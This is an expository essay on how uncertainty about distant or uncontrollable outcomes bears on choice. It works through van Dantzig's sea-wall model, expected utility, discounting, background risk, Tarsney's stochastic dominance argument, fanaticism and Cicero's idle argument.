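# Whether uncertainty about distant outcomes can limit an agent's goal-directed conduct

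## What would it mean for an unknown future to limit action?

Anyone who pursues a long-term goal has to act before knowing how things will turn out. How this ignorance should affect the choice is a question in decision theory (the study of how to choose under uncertainty), control theory (the engineering of systems that steer themselves towards a target) and ethics. It might be a reason to do less, plan less far ahead or delay the choice, or it might make no difference. The question also arises for artificial systems that plan or pursue a reward, because they too act without fully knowing the consequences.

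A town deciding how high to build a sea wall faces a version of this problem that is simple enough to calculate. The Netherlands faced it after a storm flood on 1 February 1953 killed more than 1,800 people. The government appointed a committee of hydraulic engineers to prevent a repeat, and van Dantzig, a mathematician at one of the institutes advising it, worked out how to find the height that would cost the country least in total (*Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, 1956).

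A higher wall costs more to build but makes floods rarer. From records of high tides at Hook of Holland, the institute's statisticians estimated that every extra 25 centimetres of height halves the yearly chance that the sea will rise above the wall. Suppose that chance now stands at p, the land behind the wall holds goods worth V, each metre of height costs k, and money earns interest at rate r. If the town raises the wall by X metres, the yearly chance falls to p·e^(−aX), where a measures how quickly extra height makes floods rarer. A fund that covers the expected losses of all future years must then hold p·e^(−aX)·V/r. The fund and the building cost together are smallest when

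X = (1/a) · ln(a·p·V / (r·k))

The best height for a town's flood defences is the one at which another centimetre would cost as much as the expected losses it prevents. Nobody knows when the next great storm will come, but the town can still decide how high to build by using an estimate of the storm's probability, p. Doubling that estimate adds only about 25 centimetres to the best height.

### Acts, states and outcomes

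The wall calculation is a special case of a general method. An agent is anything that chooses among acts for the sake of a goal, whether a person, a council or a computer program. Its utility for an outcome is a number that measures how strongly it prefers that outcome to others. To find the expected utility of an act, one weights the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if the agent performs the act, and adds up the results:

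EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × U(o)

Expected utility theory is the view that a rational agent chooses an act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses a decision table with a row for each act and a column for each state, meaning a way the world might be that affects the result but is outside the agent's control. Each cell holds the outcome of one act in one state.

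For the sea wall the relevant state is the future sea level. In its Sixth Assessment Report the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, put the likely rise by 2100 at 0.28 to 0.55 metres if emissions are very low and 0.63 to 1.01 metres if they are very high, and added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres. Cut down to two possibilities, and with made-up probabilities and utilities, the town's decision looks like this:

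| | Sea rises 1 m or less (probability 0.8) | Sea rises nearly 2 m (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Build a low wall | Dry, at little cost: 100 | Flooded: 0 |
| Build a high wall | Dry, at great cost: 85 | Mostly dry, at great cost: 80 |

The low wall has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, and the high wall 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 80 = 84, so the town should build the high wall. If the chance of the larger rise were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the low wall would have the higher expected utility, at 90 compared with 84.5. The two walls have equal expected utility when that chance is about 0.16.

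The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who expects rain with probability 0.6 and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If the utilities are 10 for walking dry without the umbrella, 5 for carrying it and 0 for getting wet, taking it has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

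Van Dantzig had doubts about basing a national decision on an expected value. An average makes sense for an insurer with thousands of similar policies, because good and bad luck even out across them, but a country doesn't face many comparable catastrophes. He kept the method mainly because it was simple.

An agent has influence over an outcome if the outcome, or its probability, depends on what the agent does. The town has no influence over the sea level, so its doubt about the sea is background uncertainty: uncertainty about matters that the choice does not affect. It does have influence over whether the streets flood. (Philosophers disagree about whether "P(o if A)" should reflect only what an act causes or also what the act is evidence of. For the wall both readings give the same figures, since the town's decision to build is no evidence about how far the sea will rise.)

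### Choosing more than once

A council can add to its wall later. Van Dantzig estimated that Dutch dikes sink relative to the sea by about 0.7 metres a century, and he assumed that crews would restore the lost height at fixed intervals. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention*, which later improved on his model, derives the best investment schedule, which is periodic.

Decisions of this kind form a sequential decision problem. At each step the agent is in some state, chooses an act and receives a reward, a number for how well that step went. The world then moves to a new state. *Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a set of MIT course notes, defines the transition model as the probability of each next state given the present state and the act. Unlike the states in a decision table, which the agent cannot affect, the states in a sequential problem include things that earlier acts have changed,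 such as the present height of the wall.

A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every state. A model here is the agent's own representation of how its acts change the world, and it may be wrong. A planning agent chooses acts by working out their consequences in its model. A reward maximiser chooses whatever yields the most expected reward. It may have come to do so through training, and it may or may not use a model.

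How far ahead the agent counts consequences is its planning horizon. Some problems set a last step, after which nothing counts. More often the designer picks a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, and multiplies reward by it once for each step of delay, so that the agent maximises

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With bounded rewards and γ below 1, this sum stays finite even if the task never ends. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this convenience among the reasons for discounting. The weights also set a rough horizon. Their total is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Multiplying by γ removes the first term, so S − γS = 1 and S = 1/(1−γ). An agent that receives one unit of reward at every step forever therefore values the whole stream as much as 1/(1−γ) undiscounted steps. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planners that learn from little data and can do better by looking less far ahead, uses the same expression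 for the effective planning horizon. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* adds a second measure, the number of steps that carry half the total weight.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Steps carrying half the weight | Weight on a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 7 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 20 | about 14 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 69 | 0.37 |

Discounting reduces the weight of later outcomes gradually, rather than cutting them off at the horizon. With γ at 0.9, about 35 per cent of the total weight still lies beyond the tenth step. But small changes in γ near 1 can alter behaviour substantially. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares two planning agents in simulated tasks where they could gather several observations before committing themselves. One agent gave extra value to information, and the other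 counted only reward. At 0.9 the two behaved identically, because the payoff from a long run of observations lay beyond their effective horizon. At 0.99 the information-seeking agent succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points in a diagnosis task and 22 in a gambling task.

A discount factor can represent uncertainty as well as impatience. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that discounting by γ suits a process with a 1−γ chance of ending at each step, such as a robot that may break down. An agent with a factor of 0.99 then acts as if each step had a 1 per cent chance of being the last. Interest rates discount the future in the same way in the wall problem. Van Dantzig used a net rate of 2 per cent a year in his cautious calculation, which amounts to a yearly discount factor of 0.98 and an effective horizon of about 50 years. He was uneasy about this because he could not see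 why the safety of people centuries ahead should depend on the interest rate at the time of the calculation.

### What "limit" can mean

When people say that uncertainty limits what someone does, they usually mean that the person does less, as when the town builds five metres of wall instead of six. But uncertainty can also lead to a higher wall. Van Dantzig had only rough estimates for most of his constants. Reasonable combinations of them gave a safe height of roughly 6.00 metres, while setting every constant to its worst realistic value gave 6.73 metres.

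Shortening the planning horizon changes which consequences count, so an agent may do more or less. For example, a council that ignores everything after 2060 will build a lower wall, while a fishing fleet that ignores everything after next season will fish more.

Waiting is different again, since an agent may still care about the far future while it waits, and may even wait because it cares. The gain from keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. The Working Waterfront reported that engineers at Rockaway Beach in New York planned a buried sea wall for a fairly small rise in sea level, because the smaller wall costs less now and adding height later would be easy. Planners call this method an adaptation pathway. The IPCC's *Cities and Settlements by the Sea* describes it as starting with "low-regret" steps in the near term and setting out a sequence of measures to follow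 as the future becomes clearer. The town builds some things at once and puts off those that would be expensive to get wrong.

An agent may also be unable to rank its options. A small discount on one of two equally good designs for the wall would decide between them, but it may not if the council has no way to compare the designs. The difficulty can come from values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that there may be no good answer to whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's. Van Dantzig met this difficulty in valuing human lives, and concluded that the responsible authorities would have to choose the figure because it could not be determined mathematically. The difficulty can also come from probabilities. The extreme case is cluelessness, in which an agent has no adequate ground for judging which of two acts has the better total consequences.

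### Kinds of uncertainty

Which of these responses makes sense depends partly on what kind of ignorance the agent has. A storm tide of a given height is a risk in the technical sense, because decades of records support a single probability for it.

The behaviour of the Antarctic ice sheet is a case of ambiguity, in which the agent has no single well-founded probability. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) shows four probability distributions for sea level in 2100 that treat the ice differently and diverge most when emissions are high. Analysts also differ over whether to attach a number to the extreme cases. The IPCC declined to give a likelihood for a rise approaching 2 metres, while Horton and Grandey put the 95th percentile under high emissions at 1.9 metres. Such differences could determine which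 wall the town in the table should build. If one credible method puts the chance of the larger rise at 5 per cent and another at 25, the low wall is the better choice on the first figure and the high wall on the second. Kopp and colleagues hold that this ambiguity poses a basic problem for cost-benefit analysis, which needs well-defined probabilities.

Unawareness is the failure to have conceived of a possibility. Steele and Stefansson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, stress that agents do not control which possibilities they are aware of, and that any growth in awareness takes them by surprise. Van Dantzig's paper is probably an example, because it lists reasons why the dikes would lose height against the sea, including the slow sinking of the land and the melting of Greenland's ice, but does not mention warming caused by emissions. A possibility missing from the list gets no probability,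 not even a low one. People sometimes apply the label to dangers that scientists have already thought of. In 2014, Inside Climate News' *Coasts Should Plan for 6.5 Feet Sea Level Rise by 2100* described ice-sheet behaviour as full of "unknown unknowns", yet John Mercer had warned of disaster from the West Antarctic ice sheet in 1978, as Kopp and colleagues recount. This was a case of ambiguity, because scientists knew of the danger but could not agree on its probability.

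Uncertainty can also be classified by whether it comes from chance in the process itself (aleatoric) or from the agent's lack of knowledge (epistemic). A player who knows a roulette wheel's odds still faces aleatoric uncertainty about the next spin. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a player who must pick one of several roulette wheels without knowing how any of them works. The town's uncertainty about whether a great storm will strike next winter is aleatoric, while its uncertainty about how fast the land is sinking is epistemic. Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks with study, so the distinction affects whether it is worth waiting to learn more.

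The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how much we know. A coin toss counts as chance until someone measures the coin's motion well enough to predict the result. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes from this that the distinction has a clear meaning only within a given model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and finds contradictions in how machine-learning researchers use the two terms. The rough distinction is still good enough for deciding about a wall.

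### Influence and foreseeable influence

The council knows which way the wall changes the town's chance of flooding in 2090, but the wall also changes many other things in directions nobody could predict. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. The pause delays other people by a few seconds, and they delay others in turn. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' difference almost certainly means a different child. Everything that child does, and all of its descendants, are then consequences of having stopped. Building works that redirect traffic for three years must have the same kind of effect on a far larger scale.

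Greaves argues that such effects do not die away, since the number of people affected grows with each generation. So nearly every act influences the distant future. Foreseeable influence is much rarer. Influence is foreseeable when the agent can predict its direction, and so can tell which act makes the outcome better. Greaves counts even a very improbable result as foreseeable, provided that the agent has clear reason to think one act makes it more probable than another does.

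An act's effects on history may be enormous and still make no difference when an agent compares expected utilities. Stopping for an old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant who would never have been born had the agent walked on, but the reverse is also possible, and nothing makes either story more likely. If the agent gives the two equal probability, they cancel and contribute nothing to the comparison between stopping and walking on.

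In these terms, one simple and appealing claim is that an unknowable future constrains action only if the agent believes it can influence that future. "Constrains" could mean that the agent does less, plans over a shorter horizon, delays or fails to rank its options, and the claim might hold for some of these and fail for others. If "influence" means any influence at all, an agent that accepts Greaves's argument meets the condition with almost everything it does, so the claim rules out very little. The claim rules out more if "influence" means foreseeable influence. The meaning of "future" matters too, because the town's doubt about a sea level it cannot change affects how high it should build.

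## Does a future that one cannot influence still bear on what to do?

Uncertainty about something an agent cannot influence can still bear on what the agent should do, depending on how the unknown matter enters the payoffs. *Expected Value Fanaticism* (Kosonen 2025) discusses the principle that our uncertainty about a distant place has no bearing on what we ought to do if we cannot affect what happens there. Philosophers call principles of this kind separability principles. This one looks right for Kosonen's example of Kepler-186f, a planet about 500 light-years away, because it seems odd that doubts about life there should change anyone's choices on Earth. The same thought could apply to any part of the future outside an agent's influence, but it is wrong for the sea level that a town will face in 2100.

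### Unknowns that cancel

Suppose a councillor is choosing between two designs for a playground, and she also cares a great deal about who wins next year's national election. Neither playground will change the result, and the result will not make either playground better or worse. Her utility then has two separate parts, u(A) for the act and v(s) for the state of the world. The expected utility of an act is

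EU(A) = Σ p(s) × [u(A) + v(s)] = u(A) + Σ p(s) × v(s)

Because the act does not change the probabilities, the last sum is the same for every act, and it disappears from any comparison:

EU(A) − EU(B) = u(A) − u(B)

If the first playground is worth 30 to her and the second 25, the first is better by 5 whether her party has a 10 per cent chance of winning or a 90 per cent chance. She doesn't even need a probability. It therefore makes no difference whether her ignorance about the election is ordinary risk, ambiguity or unawareness, or whether the election matters to her a thousand times more than the playground does. (People often fail to set such worries aside, but that is a fact about psychology.)

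The subtraction works only if Σ p(s) × v(s) is finite. Some probability distributions give so much weight to extreme values that they have no average, and then neither act has an expected utility. The councillor can still compare the playgrounds one state at a time, and the first is better by 5 in every state.

The choice can be clear even if the size of the advantage differs between states. If the first playground would be better by 5 under one government and by 2 under the other, she should still choose it. The general rule is the sure-thing principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists among the axioms behind expected utility theory. If an agent cannot influence whether an event happens, and she ought to choose A both supposing that it happens and supposing that it doesn't, then she ought to choose A.

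### Acting on the best estimate

In some problems, an unknown does affect how well each act turns out, but the agent can still ignore most of the uncertainty about it. The economists Herbert Simon and Henri Theil proved the main result of this kind in the 1950s. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999) illustrates it with a central bank that sets interest rates to keep inflation on target.

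Let x be the distance of inflation from its target today, and let i be the interest rate, measured from its normal level. In the next period the distance will be

x′ = a·x − b·i + ε

Here a is the share of today's inflation that persists, b is the strength with which interest rates reduce inflation, and ε is a shock that the bank can neither predict nor affect. The shocks average zero and have variance σ². The bank wants to make the expected square of x′ as small as possible, so that large misses count for much more than small ones. Write m for the part it controls, a·x − b·i. Then

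E[(m + ε)²] = m² + 2m·E[ε] + E[ε²] = m² + σ²

The middle term vanishes because the shocks average zero, and σ² is the same whatever the bank does. The bank therefore does best by setting i = (a/b)·x, which makes m zero. If a is 0.9, b is 0.6 and inflation is 2 points above target, the bank should raise the rate by 3 points, whether the typical shock is half a point or five points. Larger shocks make the bank miss its target by more, but they don't change what it should do now.

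This is certainty equivalence, which means the agent does best by acting as though its best estimate were known to be true. Unlike in the playground case, the bank still needs a forecast. If it expects a shock of size e instead of zero, the best rate becomes (a·x + e)/b. But it can ignore the spread of possible shocks around that forecast.

The full theorem covers a long series of decisions. The best act now is the one that would be best if every future shock were certain to equal its expected value, and the agent corrects for the actual shocks as they arrive. The result depends on several assumptions:

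- The situation changes linearly, as in the equation above, and the loss is quadratic.
- The shocks are simply added on, and their distribution does not depend on what the agent does.
- The agent knows how strongly its acts work, and nothing restricts how far it can act.

The last condition fails if a bank cannot take interest rates below zero. If the bank is instead unsure of b, moving the interest rate adds to the uncertainty about inflation. A later section covers this kind of uncertainty, which concerns the effects of one's own acts. According to the Bank of England, errors in measuring the economy can be harmless if they behave like another additive shock, but not if they make it hard to tell which kind of shock has occurred.

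A sea wall that is half a metre too low costs far more than one that is half a metre too high, so its loss is not quadratic, because a quadratic loss treats misses in either direction alike. Suppose the sea will either stay where it is or rise by a metre, with equal probability, and for simplicity that any rise happens at once. On van Dantzig's estimate, 25 centimetres of height halves the yearly chance of a flood, so a metre of sea-level rise doubles that chance four times, to 16 times its current level. The expected chance is then (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5 times today's. A council that treated the average rise, half a metre, as certain would plan for a chance only 4 times today's. In van Dantzig's formula, the factor of 4 adds 50 centimetres to the best height and the factor of 8.5 adds 77. The town should therefore build the wall 27 centimetres higher than it would for a certain half-metre rise,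 purely because it is uncertain about a sea level that it cannot influence.

### Why rain matters to someone who cannot stop it

The probability of rain determines whether the walker in the earlier example should carry an umbrella, even though nobody can influence the rain. Suppose this time that carrying an umbrella reduces the walker's utility by 1 unit and getting wet reduces it by 4.

| | Rain (probability p) | No rain (probability 1 − p) |
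|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | −1 | −1 |
| Leave it at home | −4 | 0 |
| Advantage of carrying | +3 | −1 |

If p is the probability of rain, the expected advantage of carrying the umbrella is 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1. This is positive when p is above 1/4, so the walker should then carry the umbrella.

The same calculation works for any two acts. Let D(s) be the advantage of A over B in state s, that is, u(A, s) − u(B, s). If the agent has no influence on the state, then

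EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ p(s) × D(s)

When D is the same in every state, as with the playgrounds, the probabilities don't affect the comparison. When D varies, they affect how much better one act is than the other. When D is positive in some states and negative in others, they can also change which act is better. So an uncontrollable matter bears on a choice if and only if it changes the difference between the acts.

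The walker can influence whether he gets wet, and the rain determines how much that influence matters. Much long-term planning works the same way. A forester cannot control the climate of the next century, but she can choose among species suited to different climates.

The difference also shows in how much an agent would gain by learning the truth. With a 1/4 chance of rain, the walker expects to lose 1 unit whether or not he carries the umbrella. A perfect forecast would reduce his expected loss to 1/4 of a unit, because he would carry the umbrella only on wet days, so the forecast is worth 3/4 of a unit to him. The councillor may badly want to know who will win the election, but knowing would not help her choose a playground.

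### Background risk

The playground calculation also assumed that the councillor's utility was the sum of its two parts. This assumption often fails for money. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2020) describes a young woman who is choosing a fund for her retirement savings and cares only about her total wealth when she retires, which is the value of the fund plus everything else she will own. The utilities of these two parts need not add up to the utility of the total, because an extra thousand pounds is usually worth more to someone who has little else. Economists call the risk in the rest of her wealth background risk.

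Suppose an agent has a wealth of 100, and her utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth. Someone offers her a gamble with an even chance of winning 70 or losing 40. Since adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the numbers, she can compare her options by multiplying the two equally likely levels of wealth under each. Taking the gamble gives 170 × 60 = 10,200, and refusing it gives 100 × 100 = 10,000. She should take the gamble, which is as good to her as having about 101 for certain.

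Now she also has an even chance of gaining or losing 50 for unrelated reasons, whatever she decides. If she takes the gamble, she ends with 220, 120, 110 or 10, all equally likely. If she refuses, she ends with 150 or 50.

| | She gains 50 elsewhere | She loses 50 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the gamble | 220 or 110, as good as a sure 156 | 120 or 10, as good as a sure 35 |
| Refuses it | 150 | 50 |

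The gamble is slightly attractive if the other risk turns out well and very unattractive if it turns out badly. Overall, taking it is as good as a sure 73 and refusing it is as good as a sure 87, so she should refuse. She cannot influence the other risk, and its average is zero, but it has reversed her decision. It would not have done so if its possible gain or loss had been less than about 18.

Economists have worked out which attitudes to risk behave like this. In 1987 Pratt and Zeckhauser studied the condition that one unwanted risk should never make another, independent one attractive. In 1996 Gollier and Pratt defined an agent as risk vulnerable if any independent background risk with an average of zero or less makes her more averse to other risks. An agent with logarithmic utility is risk vulnerable, because becoming poorer increases her caution by more than becoming richer reduces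 it. Her aversion to a small gamble can be measured as 1 divided by her wealth, so it is 0.01 when she has 100. If she is equally likely to have 50 or 150, it is either 0.02 or about 0.007, which averages 0.013.

Other agents can ignore an independent background risk. Suppose an agent's utility for wealth w is −e^(−cw), where c measures how strongly she dislikes risk. If the background adds y to her wealth, her utility becomes −e^(−cw) × e^(−cy). An independent background risk therefore multiplies the expected utility of every option by the same positive number, which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

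### When background uncertainty favours the gamble

Background uncertainty can also have the opposite effect and turn a gamble that an agent was free to refuse into one that she must take. Tarsney reached this result through a principle called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every x, it is at least as likely to produce a result at least as good as x, and for some x it is more likely to do so. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket dominates, even though the heads ticket pays more when the coin lands heads, because both give a one-in-two chance of at least $1 but only the tails ticket gives any chance of $2.

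Hardly anyone thinks it rational to choose a dominated option. The principle of avoiding such options appeals even to people who reject expected utility theory, because it uses only the ranking of outcomes, not how much better one is than another. That also means it usually rules out few options, since most gambles can turn out worse than a safe alternative.

Tarsney considers a rescue that will either save two lives or cause one death, with equal probability. Neither the rescue nor doing nothing dominates the other. But suppose the agent cares about the total good in the world, measured in lives, and is very unsure of the background total, meaning the total apart from her choice. For any target, a successful rescue brings the total up to the target if the background total is up to 2 short of it. A failed rescue lowers the total below the target if the background total is at the target or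 less than 1 above it. Success and failure are equally likely, and the range in which the rescue helps is twice as wide as the range in which it hurts. The rescue therefore improves the chance of meeting every target, and so dominates doing nothing, provided that the probability density of the background total never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of 3.

The proviso concerns the tails of the distribution, meaning how fast the probability falls for extreme values. In a Laplace distribution, which has density

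f(y) = (1/2ρ) · e^(−|y|/ρ)

the density falls by the same factor, e^(3/ρ), over every 3 units away from the centre. A spread ρ of 4.4 lives is enough to keep that factor below two. The normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, falls faster and faster, so somewhere in its tails the factor exceeds any limit. Dominance across the full range of gambles requires tails that are roughly as heavy as the Laplace distribution's or heavier. With such tails, any gamble that has a higher expected payoff than its alternative will dominate it once the background is wide enough.

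Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2020), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, discovered the same effect independently. They proved that whenever one gamble has a higher average than another, some independent background risk makes it dominant. They also showed that normally distributed noise cannot do this in general, though the noise can be almost normal, with a small chance of something more extreme. For one small bet, a background risk with a standard deviation of $3,525 was enough. They consider that much risk plausible for people who might lose a job or see house prices change.

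These results are compatible with the example of the woman who refused the gamble. Her background risk was limited to 50 in either direction. The gamble did not dominate, because it gave her a one-in-four chance of ending with only 10, while refusing guaranteed at least 50. She could not have faced a Laplace background, because it allows negative wealth, for which logarithmic utility is undefined. The agent with utility −e^(−cw) could face one, but her expected utility is finite only if c is less than 1/ρ. In that case, she would accept any gamble that the background makes dominant even without the background, because the background does not change her ranking. If c is 1/ρ or more, her expected utility is minus infinity whatever she does, so she can only use dominance to choose. Background uncertainty changes the choices of agents whose utility has an upper and a lower limit, and of those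 whose only rule is to avoid dominated options.

Tarsney thinks that rationality may require only that agents avoid dominated options. Without background uncertainty, this rule would allow almost anything, but with background uncertainty it comes close to maximising expected value. In his example, the background value follows a Laplace distribution and is 95 per cent likely to lie within 500 lives of its centre. A gamble causes one death with probability 1/2 and saves two lives with probability p. It has a positive expected value when p exceeds 0.25 and dominates doing nothing when p exceeds 0.2523.

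Expected value and dominance agree much less closely for long shots. If the prize is 2,000 lives instead of two, the expected value is positive when p exceeds 0.00025, but dominance requires a p of about 0.003, twelve times as high. Suppose an agent can either save s lives for certain or take a tiny chance of saving an enormous number. The long shot can dominate only if its probability is above roughly s divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution. For 10 lives and a width of a billion, that threshold is about one in 100 million. Below the threshold, the agent may choose to save the s lives, however large the prize.

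### Do distant galaxies matter?

Whether this applies to real agents depends on how much background uncertainty they have. Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about the total value in the universe has a huge amount, because nobody knows how large the universe is, how many beings live in it or how well their lives go. He puts the middle half of such an agent's probability distribution over that total at a billion lives wide or more. He also argues that an agent who gives any credence to a heavy-tailed distribution ends up with heavy tails overall, because the heaviest tail dominates any mixture.

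The argument is weaker for agents with narrower concerns. Someone who cares only about her village might reasonably believe that its total welfare has limits, and bounded uncertainty would not make the rescue dominant. Tarsney replies that nothing should get zero probability unless it is impossible in principle or observation has ruled it out, but he admits that this is controversial. Dominance can also depend on extremely remote possibilities. If the background were normal with a standard deviation of 100 lives, the rescue would still improve the odds of reaching every target except those more than about 4,800 lives (48 standard deviations) below the average. A total that low would practically never occur, but those targets are enough to prevent dominance.

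A more basic worry is that the agent's duty in a local emergency now depends on her doubts about beings in galaxies she can never reach. Tarsney answers with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. Methuselah can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10 per cent chance of 1,500, and it seems that he may choose either. Then he learns that a box will afterwards add or subtract a random number of years, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a spread of 10,000. A negative total means that many unhappy years. The gamble now dominates, because it gives him a 50.2 per cent chance of at least 100 happy years, compared with 50 per cent for the sure option, and it has a similar small advantage for every other total. The sure option was appealing because it guaranteed 100 years, and the box removes that guarantee.

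This makes the result easier to accept, but it is still strange that Methuselah must gamble when he doesn't know the box's number. If he could read the number before choosing, he would again be free to take the sure option, whatever the number was. Kosonen discusses a principle that rules out this pattern, called Negative Reflection: if A is not better than B given any possible answer to a question, then A is not better than B before one knows the answer.

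Insisting that what one cannot affect never matters would avoid all this, but Kosonen shows that it has drawbacks. The following table is a small version of her example, with made-up probabilities. The outcomes are numbers of happy lives, and the agent can influence lives on Earth but not on Kepler-186f.

| | Probability 0.28 | Probability 0.24 | Probability 0.24 | Probability 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
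| Safe act | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky act | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kepler-186f | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe act and Kepler-186f together | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risky act and Kepler-186f together | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If lives on Kepler-186f are counted, either act leads to a total of 1, 2, 3 or 4 lives. The risky act has a 0.28 probability of the best total and a 0.24 probability of the worst, while the safe act has these probabilities reversed, so the risky act dominates. If Kepler-186f is irrelevant, the risky act must also be better when those lives are left out. The same construction works with any number of states. With a million states, the risky act offers a chance of just over one in a million of creating a million happy lives, and by the same reasoning it must still be better than creating one happy life for certain.

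Anyone who accepts both stochastic dominance and the irrelevance of Kepler-186f is therefore committed to what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that however small the chance of winning, a large enough prize makes a gamble worth taking. People who maximise the expected number of lives already accept this, and for them Kepler-186f cancels out just as the election did. People who refuse such gambles, perhaps because they think there is a limit to how good an outcome can be, have to let events on Kepler-186f affect some of their choices on Earth. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) counts this dependence on remote events, which could include events in ancient Egypt, as a serious objection to rejecting fanaticism.

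But accepting fanaticism does not always rescue separability. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that separability contradicts stochastic dominance once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. The proof uses a game called W, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads, then creates 2 happy lives if that took one flip, 4 if it took two, 8 if it took three, and so on. Games X and Y have the same probabilities as W but each create one fewer life, so W dominates both. By separability, playing W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there.

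Russell then links the games with one extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates one fewer than twice the number W creates. If it lands tails, X and Y swap roles. Each game taken alone still has the right probabilities, but X and Y together now create exactly twice as many lives as W, however the coins fall. The two copies of W create the same total, so the pairs must be equally good, which is a contradiction. The proof works only if the distant game is correlated with the local one. Kosonen notes that one can consistently keep a narrower principle, on which distant uncertainty is irrelevant when it is probabilistically independent of everything at stake in the choice. But that principle, combined with stochastic dominance, still leads to fanaticism.

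## What if an agent is unsure whether it has any influence?

Agents are often less certain about what they can affect than the town was, which knew that it could not lower the sea. A patient may not know whether any treatment will help, and a resident may not know whether the council reads letters. According to an ancient argument, nothing anyone does makes a difference, so there is no need for them to wonder.

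### The idle argument

Cicero's *De Fato* (On Fate), written in 44 BC and translated by H. Rackham in 1942, reports what philosophers called the idle argument. They gave it that name because anyone who accepted it would do nothing at all. It concerns a sick person who is wondering whether to call a doctor:

1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
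3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The argument does not depend on fate. Cicero points out that replacing "you are fated to recover" with "it has always been true that you will recover" leads to the same conclusion. The argument is therefore also a problem for people who don't believe in fate but think every statement about the future is already true or false.

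Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the argument. He thought that some events are fated whatever anyone does, such as Socrates dying on a certain day, while others are fated together with the acts that bring them about. Laius may be fated to have a son, but he won't have one without sleeping with a woman, and Milo won't wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. A patient may likewise be fated both to call a doctor and to recover as a result. The first premise is then false, because the patient would not have recovered without the doctor.

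Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, was not satisfied with this reply. He argued that if earlier causes determine everything, then nothing is in our power, and since something clearly is in our power, not everything can be fated. This is an objection to fate, but it doesn't support the idle argument. Even if earlier causes determined that the patient would call the doctor, the treatment could still cure him.

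A made-up example shows where the idle argument goes wrong. Suppose recovery is worth 100 to the patient, the doctor's fee costs him 5, and his chance of recovery is 0.9 if he calls the doctor and 0.5 if he doesn't.

| | Recovers | Does not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the doctor | 95 | −5 |
| Does not call | 100 | 0 |

Calling the doctor has an expected utility of 0.9 × 95 − 0.1 × 5 = 85, compared with 50 for not calling, even though calling is worse by 5 in both columns. Using the sure-thing principle to reject the call as a waste of money would be a mistake, because the principle covers only events that the agent cannot influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who makes the same mistake when he decides not to study for an exam because the effort would be wasted whether he is going to pass or fail.

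Chrysippus's reply doesn't show that calling a doctor is always worthwhile. Some illnesses may have an outcome that, like the death of Socrates, no treatment can change. A patient who cannot tell whether he has such an illness must judge how likely the doctor is to make a difference.

### Doubt about influence as a probability

The philosopher David Lewis used the term "dependency hypothesis" for a full account of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on her acts. An agent who is unsure of her influence can give each hypothesis a probability, as she would with any other unknown.

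In the simplest case there are only two hypotheses. With probability p the act matters and brings a benefit B. Otherwise the outcome is the same whether or not she acts. The act costs c in either case, so

EU(act) − EU(do nothing) = p(B − c) + (1 − p)(−c) = pB − c

The act is worth doing when pB exceeds c. For the patient, B is 100 and c is 5. If the doctor never does harm, p is 0.4, the amount by which treatment raises the chance of recovery. Then pB − c is 35, which is the difference between 85 and 50. The decision about the umbrella has the same form, with p as the probability of rain.

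The rule treats two kinds of pessimism about influence the same way. One patient may believe he will probably get well without help, and another may believe he will probably die even with help. If both think the doctor has the same chance of making a difference, they have equally good reason to call.

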